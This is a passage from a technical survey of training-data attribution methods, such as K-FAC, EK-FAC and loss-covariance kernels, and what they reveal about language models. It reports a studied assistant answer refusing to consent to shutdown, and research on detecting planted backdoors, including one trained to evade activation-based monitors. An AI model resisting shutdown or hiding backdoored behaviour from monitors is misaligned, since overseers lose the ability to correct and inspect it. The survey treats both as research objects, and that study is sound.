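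They took this scheme from **TrackStar**, a method for language models that Chang and colleagues published in 2025. TrackStar compresses the gradients before estimating curvature. It multiplies each compressed gradient ĝ by its transpose to form the matrix ĝĝᵀ, then averages these matrices over the training data to get an autocorrelation matrix. It whitens the gradients with this matrix and takes the cosine between them. Because the gradients use the actual labels, the autocorrelation matrix is a compressed version of the empirical Fisher.

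TrackStar also mixes in an autocorrelation matrix computed from the test queries to reduce the weight of directions that are prominent in many of them. As a result, the similarity of two texts depends partly on the other queries in the set.

The argument that random projection preserves inner products doesn't apply when the product includes an inverse matrix. In the three-point example, the gradients of A and B were (10, 1) and (10, −1), the curvatures were 100 and 1, and the corrected similarity was 0. Suppose we compress each gradient to a single number by adding its entries. A becomes 11, B becomes 9, and the compressed curvature is 101, so the corrected similarity becomes 99/101, or about 0.98.

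Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that, without damping, a percentage bound on the error can hold for all pairs only if k is at least the **rank** of the curvature matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the curvature isn't zero. In a large network, it is often close to the number of training examples.

With damping λ, k only has to grow in proportion to the **effective dimension**,

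Σ cⱼ / (cⱼ + λ)

where cⱼ is the curvature in direction j. A direction whose curvature is far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. If 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and a million have 0.0001, the rank is 1,001,000, but with λ = 0.01 the effective dimension is about 10,900.

Random projection adds a further error for new test points, because part of a test gradient may lie in directions where the curvature matrix is zero. In the exact formula, that part has no effect on similarity to the training points, but the projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient. Hu and colleagues show that this leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

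### Two small matrices per layer

James Martens and Roger Grosse published **K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015, originally as a way to speed up training. It leaves out curvature that links different layers and simplifies the curvature within each layer, using the fact that a gradient entry is an activation times an error signal.

Take one linear layer and one data point, with activations a entering the layer and error signals e at its outputs. The layer's gradient is the table eaᵀ. Instead of the layer's full curvature matrix, K-FAC stores two averages over the training inputs:

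A = average of aaᵀ
S = average of eeᵀ

The errors in S are computed using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, so K-FAC approximates the Fisher information rather than the empirical Fisher. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, A and S together have 34 million entries, while the full matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

To correct a gradient table, K-FAC multiplies it by S⁻¹ on the left and A⁻¹ on the right. This turns eaᵀ into (S⁻¹e)(A⁻¹a)ᵀ. Let the other data point have activations b and error signals d, so that its gradient is dbᵀ. The layer's inner product splits into two factors as it did without the correction, and the corrected similarity is

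(aᵀA⁻¹b) × (eᵀS⁻¹d)

The first factor is the similarity of the whitened activations, and the second is the similarity of the whitened errors. Whitening gives less weight to patterns that are strong in nearly every input, so a few activations that are large for every input no longer make all data points look alike. Two points are close in this layer if they give it similar inputs, judged by what distinguishes them from the rest, and require similar corrections.

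K-FAC is exact in the house example. The model has one layer and one output, so S is 1 and A is the Hessian, including the off-diagonal entry that the diagonal approximation dropped.

In a language model, the layer's gradient is a sum of tables eₜaₜᵀ, one for each position t in the text. With u counting the positions in the other text, the similarity becomes

Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜᵀA⁻¹bᵤ) × (eₜᵀS⁻¹dᵤ)

Two texts of 500 tokens each (words or pieces of words) have 250,000 pairs of tokens, one from each text, in every layer. The formula treats all pairs alike, so a phrase near the start of one text can match a phrase near the end of the other. Each pair's term can be positive or negative, so a few strong matches may outweigh thousands of weak ones, or many moderate ones may cancel out.

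Averaging activations and errors separately is accurate only if they vary independently. Take a layer with one input activation a and one output error e. For half of the examples, a² is 9 and e² is 1, and for the other half the values are swapped. The true curvature is the average of a²e², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 5 × 5 = 25, so it divides by a number almost three times too large.

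**EK-FAC**, from 2018, corrects this. It keeps the directions that A and S define but measures the average squared gradient along each one instead of multiplying two averages. In the example, it stores the correct value, 9. For the large layer, it stores 16.8 million numbers on top of K-FAC's 34 million and requires another pass over the data. The directions can also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to language models with up to about 50 billion weights.

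### Solving for one gradient at a time

Iterative methods don't store a curvature matrix at all. They only need its product with a given vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. To find v = (C + λI)⁻¹g, one starts from a guess and repeats

v ← v − α[(C + λI)v − g]

with a small step size α. The bracket is zero once v is correct. Koh and Liang used a version called LiSSA, which estimates C from a random batch of data at each step. One solution v serves for comparing a query with every training point, but each new query needs its own run, often with thousands of steps.

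The number of steps matters because directions with low curvature converge last. Starting from zero, J steps give approximately the same result as running to convergence with extra damping of 1/(αJ). Suppose the step size α is 0.01, J is 1,000 and the damping λ is zero. In a direction with a curvature of 50, the gradient is correctly multiplied by 1/50. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, it should be multiplied by 1,000 but is only multiplied by about 10.

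Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined iteration with EK-FAC. Their method, **ASTRA**, starts from EK-FAC's estimate and rescales each step by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, so that steep and flat directions converge at similar speeds. It usually took fewer than 200 steps.

*DataInf* (2023), a method for fine-tuned language and image models, replaces the iteration with a single formula. It averages the inverses of the individual examples' curvature matrices instead of inverting their average. This approximation can be very inaccurate. If two examples have curvatures of 1 and 99 in some direction, the inverse of the average is 0.02, but the average of the inverses is about 0.5. With damping of 100, the two results are 0.0067 and 0.0075, so the approximation is much more accurate when damping is strong.

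### Does a better approximation help?

Researchers usually judge these approximations with the **linear datamodelling score**. They retrain the model on many random halves of the training set and record each new model's result on a test point. They add up the similarities between the test point and the examples in each half, and check whether these sums rank the halves in the same order as the recorded results. A score of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance. The score measures the effects of retraining rather than similarity itself, but it is much less noisy than a test that removes one example at a time.

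In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed, using 1,617 8 × 8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. The scores were mostly higher when the matrix was closer to the exact Hessian. The Hessian itself did best, closely followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, then the Gauss-Newton matrix without links between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC.

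They also split the decline from the Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. The table gives each step's share of the total for an eight-layer network, after 10 and after 1,000 passes through the training data:

| Simplification | Error in the inverse, 10 passes | Lost score, 10 passes | Error in the inverse, 1,000 passes | Lost score, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | under 1% | 5% |
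| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Full layer matrices to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The steps that distort the inverse most don't always lower the score most. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 4% of the error but 72% of the lost score. K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, its estimates of curvature along each direction, accounted for most of the error in many settings, but correcting them never accounted for more than 46% of the lost score. The paper's abstract nonetheless attributes most of both the error and the lost score to these eigenvalues.

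Late in training the methods' scores were close together, so the right-hand column divides up a small total difference. Hong and colleagues also dropped directions with almost no curvature instead of using damping, so the results may not carry over to the damped versions that people use on large models. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with compressed gradients from language models, found no clear benefit from EK-FAC over K-FAC.

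Wang and colleagues tested larger networks, including image classifiers and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned 1,000 models to get the true answers for GPT-2 alone. ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost all settings, and around 0.5 in many of them. It improved most on EK-FAC for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR10 photographs, where it scored 0.6 after averaging over networks trained from different random seeds, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle convolutional layers.

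Since ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same gradients and damping, this is good evidence that a poor inverse was lowering the scores. The same problem may explain some of the disappointing results for influence functions in earlier comparisons, because LiSSA often stops before the flat directions have converged.

### How much damping

Damping decides how much the flat directions count. Suppose two gradients both have an entry of 10 in a direction with a curvature of 100, and an entry of 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001. Their contributions to the similarity are:

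| Damping λ | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |

Without damping, the flat direction contributes almost all of the similarity, although both gradients are small in that direction. If one of the two small entries had the opposite sign, the similarity would fall from 101 to −99, and entries this small can easily be noise. With very strong damping, the steep direction contributes 10,000 times as much as the flat one, as it does in raw similarity.

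But some flat directions carry information. Wang and colleagues computed similarity in networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold. The scores rose substantially as they lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.00001. Strong damping would have suppressed much of this information.

It is hard to choose a single λ for the whole network because the scale of the curvature differs between layers. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, set λ separately for each weight matrix, at a tenth of its average curvature. This also restores some of the invariance that a fixed λ breaks. If we multiply one weight matrix by α and compensate elsewhere, its gradients shrink by a factor of α and its curvature by α². Its λ shrinks by α² too, so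 the matrix's contribution to the similarity stays the same.

Damping and compression also have to be chosen together, because less damping raises the effective dimension, and each compressed gradient then needs more numbers. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which storing more numbers per gradient didn't always improve the results, and the best amount to store depended on the damping.

### One bit per number

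Heo and colleagues wanted to store the training gradients once and reuse them for any later query. Random directions waste some of the space, so their method chooses the directions from the data. It whitens each gradient with EK-FAC and keeps the directions with the most curvature, up to 262,144 per weight matrix. It then finds combinations of these directions, for example 2,048, along which the training gradients are largest on average. It stores only the sign of each resulting number, plus one scale per weight matrix, but keeps the query's gradient at full precision.

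Storing a sign takes one bit instead of sixteen, so the same space holds sixteen times as many directions. With 2,048 directions per weight matrix, the storage for one training example of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, falls as follows:

| Model size (weights) | Full gradient | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 GB | 29 KB |
| 7 billion | 13 GB | 58 KB |
| 13 billion | 25 GB | 72 KB |
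| 32 billion | 62 GB | 116 KB |

The chosen directions also take up storage, 481 gigabytes for the largest model. That is more than the compressed gradients take up unless the collection has more than about four million examples.

On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues tested the method against 100 models retrained on random halves of the data. It scored higher with 96 kilobytes per example than every other compression method did with 1,536. It came close to uncompressed K-FAC with 384 kilobytes, while K-FAC needs 162 megabytes.

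Damping probably explains why keeping only the directions with the most curvature can work even though Wang and colleagues found that flat directions matter. After damped whitening, directions with curvature far below λ contribute little to the training gradients, so dropping them has little effect. Wang and colleagues used a very small λ in their test, so the flat directions still had a large effect.

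Retraining OLMo 2 would have taken too much computation, so Heo and colleagues instead checked whether the compressed scores ranked 1,000 training examples in the same order as full EK-FAC. On GPT-2, methods that agreed better with EK-FAC also predicted the results of retraining better, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 depending on the measure of agreement. The results for the larger models are therefore good evidence that the compression preserves EK-FAC's ranking, but only indirect evidence that the ranking predicts the results of retraining.

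### The case for no correction

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) argue that the identity matrix is a better substitute for C than it looks. They estimate a model's uncertainty about a single prediction as gᵀC⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the predicted probability. Replacing C with the identity reduces this to the squared length of g.

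Part of their argument is about data. The developers of most language models don't release the training data, so outsiders have to estimate curvature from other texts, which may distort it. To test this, Grünefeld and colleagues trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They estimated the curvature of its last layer from posts on all topics, from posts in one subject area, or not at all, and compared the resulting rankings of uncertainty with those from a pooled estimate:

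| Source of the curvature matrix | Rank correlation with the pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Representative sample of all topics | 0.984 |
| Identity matrix | 0.979 |
| Science posts only | 0.962 |
| Recreation posts only | 0.946 |
| Computing posts only | 0.928 |
| Politics and religion posts only | 0.920 |

Posts from a single area made the model look too certain about that area. Anyone who estimates curvature from whatever text is available runs this risk, though it doesn't arise for models with public training data, such as OLMo 2. The high correlation for the identity matrix means that the correction hardly changed the ranking in this test, so there was little to gain from any matrix.

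The other part of the argument is about size. Large networks have strong curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest. In the flat directions damping dominates, so the damped inverse is close to I/λ, a multiple of the identity. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with the expansion

(H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − H/λ + H²/λ² − …)

and justifies it by the low rank of the Hessian H. But low rank isn't enough. The series converges only if the largest curvature is smaller than λ, and a matrix of rank one can have a curvature of any size.

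Where the gradients lie matters more. If we add a billion flat directions to the three-point example, and none of the gradients extend into them, the damped inverse with λ = 0.01 is a multiple of the identity in all but two directions. The corrected cosine between A and B is still only 0.005, compared with a raw cosine of 0.98. Real gradients behave partly like this, because a curvature matrix built from the training gradients contains every direction in which they extend.

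The identity also works better for measuring uncertainty than for measuring similarity. A squared length is a sum of positive terms, so reweighting them often leaves the order of the points unchanged. An inner product has positive and negative terms, and reweighting them can change which outweigh the others. In the three-point example, the identity ranks the lengths correctly, with A and B tied and D shorter, but it gives B as the nearest neighbour of A, while the corrected measure gives D.

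Even for uncertainty, the evidence is mixed. Grünefeld and colleagues compared squared gradient length with a far more thorough calculation that samples many plausible settings of the weights. Including curvature added almost nothing in classification, but in a nonlinear regression it raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.93. As classifiers grew, the rank correlation without curvature fell from 0.97 at 12 weights to 0.66 at about 17,000, then rose to 0.87 at a million. In a separate test, it stayed above 0.96 for networks of up to 67 million weights, but the reference calculation in that test ignored all links between weights, which favours replacing the curvature with the identity matrix.

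Grünefeld and colleagues also cite evidence from much larger models, reporting that in the *DataInf* experiments LiSSA gave the same results as no correction on a model with 13 billion weights. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests another explanation, that LiSSA, which usually starts from the uncorrected gradient, may have stopped too soon to move far from it. A 2026 result from Kowal and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Grünefeld and colleagues report that, on models with about 7 billion weights, a measure that compares examples with a chosen concept did as well without curvature as with EK-FAC, and ran 20 times as fast.

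On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues used retraining as an independent check and found that EK-FAC predicted its results better than the raw inner product did. They didn't include the raw cosine in the comparison, though it had done much better than the inner product on small classifiers.

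## Measuring closeness by how losses vary together

The estimates of curvature-corrected similarity described so far use two gradients and an approximation of the inverse curvature matrix. We can instead make many small random changes to the trained weights, without letting the training loss rise much, and record each data point's loss after each change. If two points' losses tend to rise and fall together, they depend on the weights in similar ways. Adam and colleagues call the covariance of the two losses the **loss kernel**.

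### Sampling the weights

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, as the rescaled ReLU networks showed, so details of the one setting that training happened to reach may mean little. Adam and colleagues therefore study the region of low training loss around the trained weights w\*. They draw weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−½γ‖w − w\*‖²)

where L is the average training loss. (They write the formula with the total loss, so β here is their β times the number of training examples.) The first factor makes weights with a high training loss improbable, and β sets how strictly. The second is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the trained weights. It keeps the samples near this particular solution. A weight that the training loss leaves free typically moves by about 1/√γ.

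For data points a and b with losses ℓₐ and ℓ_b, the loss kernel and its normalised form are

K(a, b) = Cov[ℓₐ(w), ℓ_b(w)]

R(a, b) = K(a, b) / √(K(a, a) K(b, b))

R is the ordinary correlation between the two losses, from −1 to 1, and 1 − R serves as a distance.

Nobody can draw from this distribution exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is **stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics**, which resembles ordinary training with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point:

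1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. Pick a small random batch of training examples and compute the gradient ĝ of their average loss.
3. Update the weights by w ← w − (η/2)[βĝ + γ(w − w\*)] + √η ξ, where η is a small step size and ξ is fresh random noise.
4. Run every data point of interest through the network and write down its loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times, usually discarding the first draws, and then run more such chains from w\*.
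6. For each pair of points, compute the covariance or correlation of their two lists of losses.

Step 2 needs one gradient per batch, and step 4 needs none. For photographs, Adam and colleagues ran 15 chains and kept 500 draws from each, which gave every photograph a list of 7,500 losses. This took three hours on four A100 chips for 10,000 photographs.

### The link to gradients

Suppose that the training loss is quadratic near w\*, with Hessian H, and write δ for w − w\*. At the end of training the average gradient is zero, so the logarithm of the sampling probability is, up to a constant,

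−½ δᵀ(βH + γI)δ

This is a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix is Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹. If each point's loss is also linear in the weights, it changes by gᵀδ, and the covariance of two losses is

Cov[gₐᵀδ, g_bᵀδ] = gₐᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g_b

Factoring 1/β out of this expression gives the curvature-corrected similarity with damping γ/β. Sampling has the same effect as applying the inverse matrix, because the weights move far in directions where the training loss is flat and only a little where it is steep. The correlation R is then the curvature-corrected cosine.

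Under the same assumptions, the list of losses is a random projection of the whitened gradient, obtained without computing the gradient. With 7,500 independent draws, an estimated correlation near zero would typically be off by about 0.01. Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

By this formula, the settings Adam and colleagues used for photographs, β = 20 and γ = 4,000, give a damping of 200 on the scale of the average loss, compared with 0.1 for RelatIF's CIFAR10 network. If the losses were exactly linear, the loss kernel at these settings would differ from raw gradient similarity only in the network's steepest directions.

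### What curvature adds when the gradient is zero

Losses are not linear in the weights, however. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, expand each loss one term further and obtain

K(a, b) ≈ gₐᵀΣg_b + ½ tr(HₐΣH_bΣ)

where Hₐ is the Hessian of the loss on point a alone and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term doesn't contain the gradients, so it can be large even when both are zero.

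In the house model the expansion is exact. If c is the covariance of two houses' predicted prices under the random changes, and r and r′ are their residuals, then

K = r r′ c + ½c²

The first term is the gradient measure, and the second does not depend on the sale prices. The table shows the loss correlation of the 50 m² house with three other houses for three values of β, with γ = 0. One of these three houses is a new 52 m² house that sold for exactly the predicted price, so its gradient is zero.

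| β | Typical shift in the 50 m² prediction | 52 m² house | 52 m² house, predicted exactly | 100 m² house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.98 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| 0.001 | 46 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

When the changes are small, the correlations are close to the curvature-corrected cosines, and the houses of 50 and 52 m² are near opposites. When the changes shift predictions by much more than the residual of 10, the original errors hardly matter. Any large shift in the price per square metre or the base price then increases the loss on both houses, so their correlation is high.

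The choice of β can therefore reverse a similarity, and something like this may happen in real networks. Kreer and colleagues compared loss covariance with EK-FAC on an image network. For a photograph of a lemon, loss covariance classed training photographs of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC classed them as harmful. They suggest that both could be right at different resolutions, because oranges help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell lemons from oranges. They also found few strongly negative correlations. The second term in the formula could explain this, since it is never negative when both points' losses are bowl-shaped in the weights.

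### Two kinds of arithmetic

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a case where theory predicts the answer. Suppose a network solves two tasks with two separate sets of weights. The training loss is then the sum of two terms, one for each set, so its exponential factors into a product over the two sets. The Gaussian factors in the same way. The two sets of weights therefore vary independently, and the covariance between the losses on an example from each task is exactly zero.

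They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, which means working with remainders after division by 97. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were clustered tightly around zero, while many between problems of the same kind were much larger. On a map of the distances, the two tasks formed separate groups. A small third group contained the problems that divide zero by another number, for which the answer is always zero.

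This was an easy test because each task had its own symbols, so the weights representing the input symbols were separate from the start. That would also make the tasks easier to tell apart using raw gradients. Adam and colleagues don't know whether the rest of the network used separate weights, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm its explanation.

### A map of ImageNet

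ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree. A fox terrier, for instance, is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for an Inception network on 10,000 photographs outside its training set, and drew a map with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

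Animals and man-made things occupied different parts of the map, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs, primates, birds, insects and musical instruments each formed a region. The closest pairs often shared a texture, shape, colour or layout, such as fluffy coats, round objects or cluttered rooms. Adam and colleagues also took each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours, excluding those with the same label. These neighbours shared a branch of WordNet with the photograph more often than chance, especially when the photograph had a very specific label.

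Adam and colleagues removed the links between photographs with the same label before drawing the maps because the measure has a flaw. Random changes to the weights of the output layer raise or lower the loss on all photographs with the same label together, whatever the photographs look like. Even on an untrained network, they could recover every label with only ten sampling steps. The same flaw undermined the raw gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the identical class test. Without those links, the map of the untrained network showed almost no structure, so the WordNet pattern in the trained network must come mostly from training.

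The map also depends on γ. At γ = 100, where a free weight typically moves by 0.1, neighbours tended to share an average colour. As γ rose to 1,300, where a free weight moves by about 0.03, colour mattered less and WordNet mattered much more. The kernel became fairly stable between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500. Agreement with WordNet at a high γ shows that the network contains this structure, but a different γ gives different neighbours for the same network.

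The trend doesn't clearly favour the curvature correction either. A higher γ means more damping, so if the losses were linear, the measure would have approached the raw gradient cosine as agreement with WordNet improved. Higher values also made the sampler settle faster, so some of the improvement may be due to reduced noise. Adam and colleagues didn't map the same photographs with gradients or activations, which would have shown whether the sampling was worth the computation.

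### From covariance to influence

Kreer and colleagues use the same covariance to estimate the influence of training data. Suppose training point i gets a small extra weight ε in the average loss. Each setting of the weights then has its probability multiplied by exp(−εβℓᵢ), up to a constant, so settings with a low loss on i become more likely. If the loss on j also tends to be low there, the expected loss on j falls. Differentiating the expected loss gives

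dE[ℓⱼ]/dε = −β Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ]

This is the **Bayesian influence function** (Kreer and colleagues leave β out of the definition, which changes only the scale). Unlike the classical formula, it holds exactly even when the loss isn't quadratic or the Hessian isn't invertible. But it describes an average over a distribution of weight settings, whereas training produces a single setting.

One practical advantage is that the sampler yields correlations between all pairs of tokens without extra computation, because a language model produces a loss for every token in a text. On Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the strongest correlations included "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". Results for whole texts were less satisfying. When Kreer and colleagues ranked 400 training texts by their influence on an assistant's answer about its goals,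 neither their method nor EK-FAC found texts with an obvious connection to the answer. The top texts by loss covariance mostly shared common tokens with it, including full stops.

They also tested how well the estimates predicted the results of retraining, using the linear datamodelling score. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR10, they retrained 100 models on random subsets and repeated the experiment five times. Loss covariance did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small sets of training data and slightly worse on large ones. Both scored higher than the raw inner product and TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection before correcting for curvature. The scores varied a lot between repeats.

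Matching EK-FAC on this kind of network is a modest achievement, because Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC scored far below ASTRA on a ResNet-9. Beating the raw inner product is more informative. The settings imply a damping of 50, so a purely linear calculation would put the two measures close together unless the network has curvature of at least 50. Either the network has that much curvature or the terms beyond the gradient contribute something useful, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

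The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a much smaller model, on Wikipedia passages and again retrained 100 times:

| Measure | Linear datamodelling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Raw gradient inner product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Loss covariance | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 result was the best from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler, because nobody yet knows how to choose β, γ and the step size for language models, and its usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks. Their explanation is plausible, but a measure that needs this much tuning is hard to trust when there are no retraining results to check it against.

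Whether sampling saves computation depends on the model and the number of data points. EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling on the ResNet-9, which has only two million weights. On the largest Pythia model tested, with 400 training texts and 18 queries, sampling was about a hundred times faster, because EK-FAC first has to estimate its matrices from a large body of text. But sampling has to run every text through the model for each draw, so comparing queries with a million training texts over 2,000 draws would take two billion runs. A gradient method needs one gradient per text.

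### Correlation and cause

The losses on two points can vary together even if the model learned nothing about either point from the other. Adam and colleagues therefore present the kernel as a way to find related examples and suggest hypotheses, which would then need testing through direct experiments on the network.

Influence scores can identify training examples relevant to a behavior without predicting how reweighting those examples will change it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken a language model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the data and retrained four models. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers in the same examples with refusals made the models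 decline much more often, and the effect was larger than with randomly chosen examples.

Luo and colleagues used loss covariance only as a second check. Like EK-FAC, it predicted that the rewritten answers would push the model further towards declining. But both methods estimate the effect of a slight reweighting, so the warning applies to both.

### One solution at one moment

The Gaussian factor makes the kernel specific to one trained network. A network trained from different starting weights has its own low-loss region and may have different neighbours, as K and Søgaard found for gradient measures. Like damping, the Gaussian treats all weights alike, so rescaling a ReLU layer still changes the kernel. This sensitivity to rescaling was part of the reason for studying a whole region of weights instead of one setting, but sampling the region only partly removes it. Adam and colleagues hope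 that a future version defined on unlimited data would remove it completely.

Similarities also change during training. In the Inception network, a rough division between animals and things appeared by step 710, a cluster of dogs by step 1,388, and many finer groups by step 3,290. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that a similarity can also change sign. They trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from mammals, and then dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network with the sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt while it was learning to separate birds from mammals. Retraining without the dog produced the same pattern. Removing the dog for only a short period made the most difference when the measured influence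 was at its peak.

In Pythia models, learning to predict opening delimiters such as brackets improved predictions of closing ones very early in training, and vice versa, but later learning either began to worsen predictions of the other. This is a reason for caution with TracIn and other methods that add up effects over training, since an early benefit and a later harm can cancel out, leaving a total that may be correct but shows neither.

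### Losses and activations

Adam and colleagues call the relation between loss correlation and similarity of activations a key open question. Two later papers provide partial evidence.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) looked for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, such as those that trigger a hidden behaviour planted during training. They flagged an input if its loss correlated only weakly with the losses on a set of trusted examples. Because a new input has no label, they used the model's own output as the label. In one test, they used a language model that had been trained to keep its activations looking normal even when the hidden behaviour was active. The loss method separated normal from abnormal inputs perfectly, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and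 1 is perfect.

So two inputs can have similar activations but weakly related losses, at least when someone has arranged it. However, the abnormal inputs also led to a different kind of answer, so some of the low correlation may come from the answers rather than from how the model produced them. This is less of a problem in the tests on image networks, because the trusted set included ordinary images of the class that the network wrongly assigned. The method did well there too, though it took more computation than comparing activations.

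Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, found more overlap. They measured how the loss on each of 780,000 tokens varied together with quantities tied to individual components of Pythia-14M, then sorted tokens with similar profiles into 510 groups, such as sentence openings, exponents and the brackets in function calls. Half of the groups matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into separate patterns, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The other half could be structure that activations don't reveal, but it could also reflect differences between the two models or features the autoencoder missed.

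## What language models treat as alike

Two texts with similar gradients in a language model might share words, a grammatical pattern, a subject or a method of calculation, and the similarity score alone doesn't show which.

### Shared words and shared themes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provided the first evidence from large models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators used EK-FAC to search at least ten million training texts for the ones that most raised the probability of a given short text, such as an answer from an AI assistant.

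In one answer, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. Another was about a coalition government that, in the writer's view, had no right to "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text came from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next most influential described a man close to death in a desert. These two texts have few words in common with the answer but share its theme of wanting to go on living.

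A second answer contained the phrase "a race to the bottom". The smaller model's top text was a complaint about parody that used the same phrase, and the larger model's was a discussion of how to design an AI system's goals.

Even in the large models, a training text on the same subject had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the question came before the phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to almost zero.

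A surprising neighbour such as the man in the desert may appear because the model uses the same weights in similar ways for both texts, or it may appear by accident because the estimate is poor. The 2023 experiments don't settle which. On the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC's estimates tracked the proximal Bregman response function better than raw inner products did, and the top texts by raw inner product had no noticeable relation to the answers. But the more abstract neighbours appeared in the 52-billion-weight model, where nobody ran this check.

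The researchers also selected which examples to print. Some highly ranked texts owed nearly all their influence to a few tokens and often looked irrelevant. The researchers marked these as spurious and usually showed the next-ranked text instead. They didn't know whether such texts reflected an error in the method or something real about the model.

### Procedures, facts and word matching

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues asked whether models solve simple mathematical problems by recalling answers (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They used EK-FAC to rank five million training documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

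In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on other questions of the same kind. The factual questions, however, mostly depended on different documents from one another. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. They almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions there, even when the answers appeared elsewhere in the five million documents.

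They conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents. But questions of the same kind also share much of their wording, so the correlation could come from shared phrasing instead of a shared procedure. The content of the documents is better evidence. For most of the slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation.

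The factual results look weak compared with those of BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which BM25 did better than gradient measures. In 2022 it outperformed TracIn and embedding similarity at finding the training texts that supported a fact. In 2025 Chang and colleagues found that it also outperformed TrackStar, their own gradient measure, at finding texts that state a fact.

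BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same texts for an untrained network. Its success shows that word matching is a good way to find statements of a fact, but it doesn't show which texts the model learned the fact from.

### Training with and without a property

To find out what a model learned from which texts, Sindlinger and colleagues controlled the training data:

1. They chose a property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, and found the training sentences that had it.
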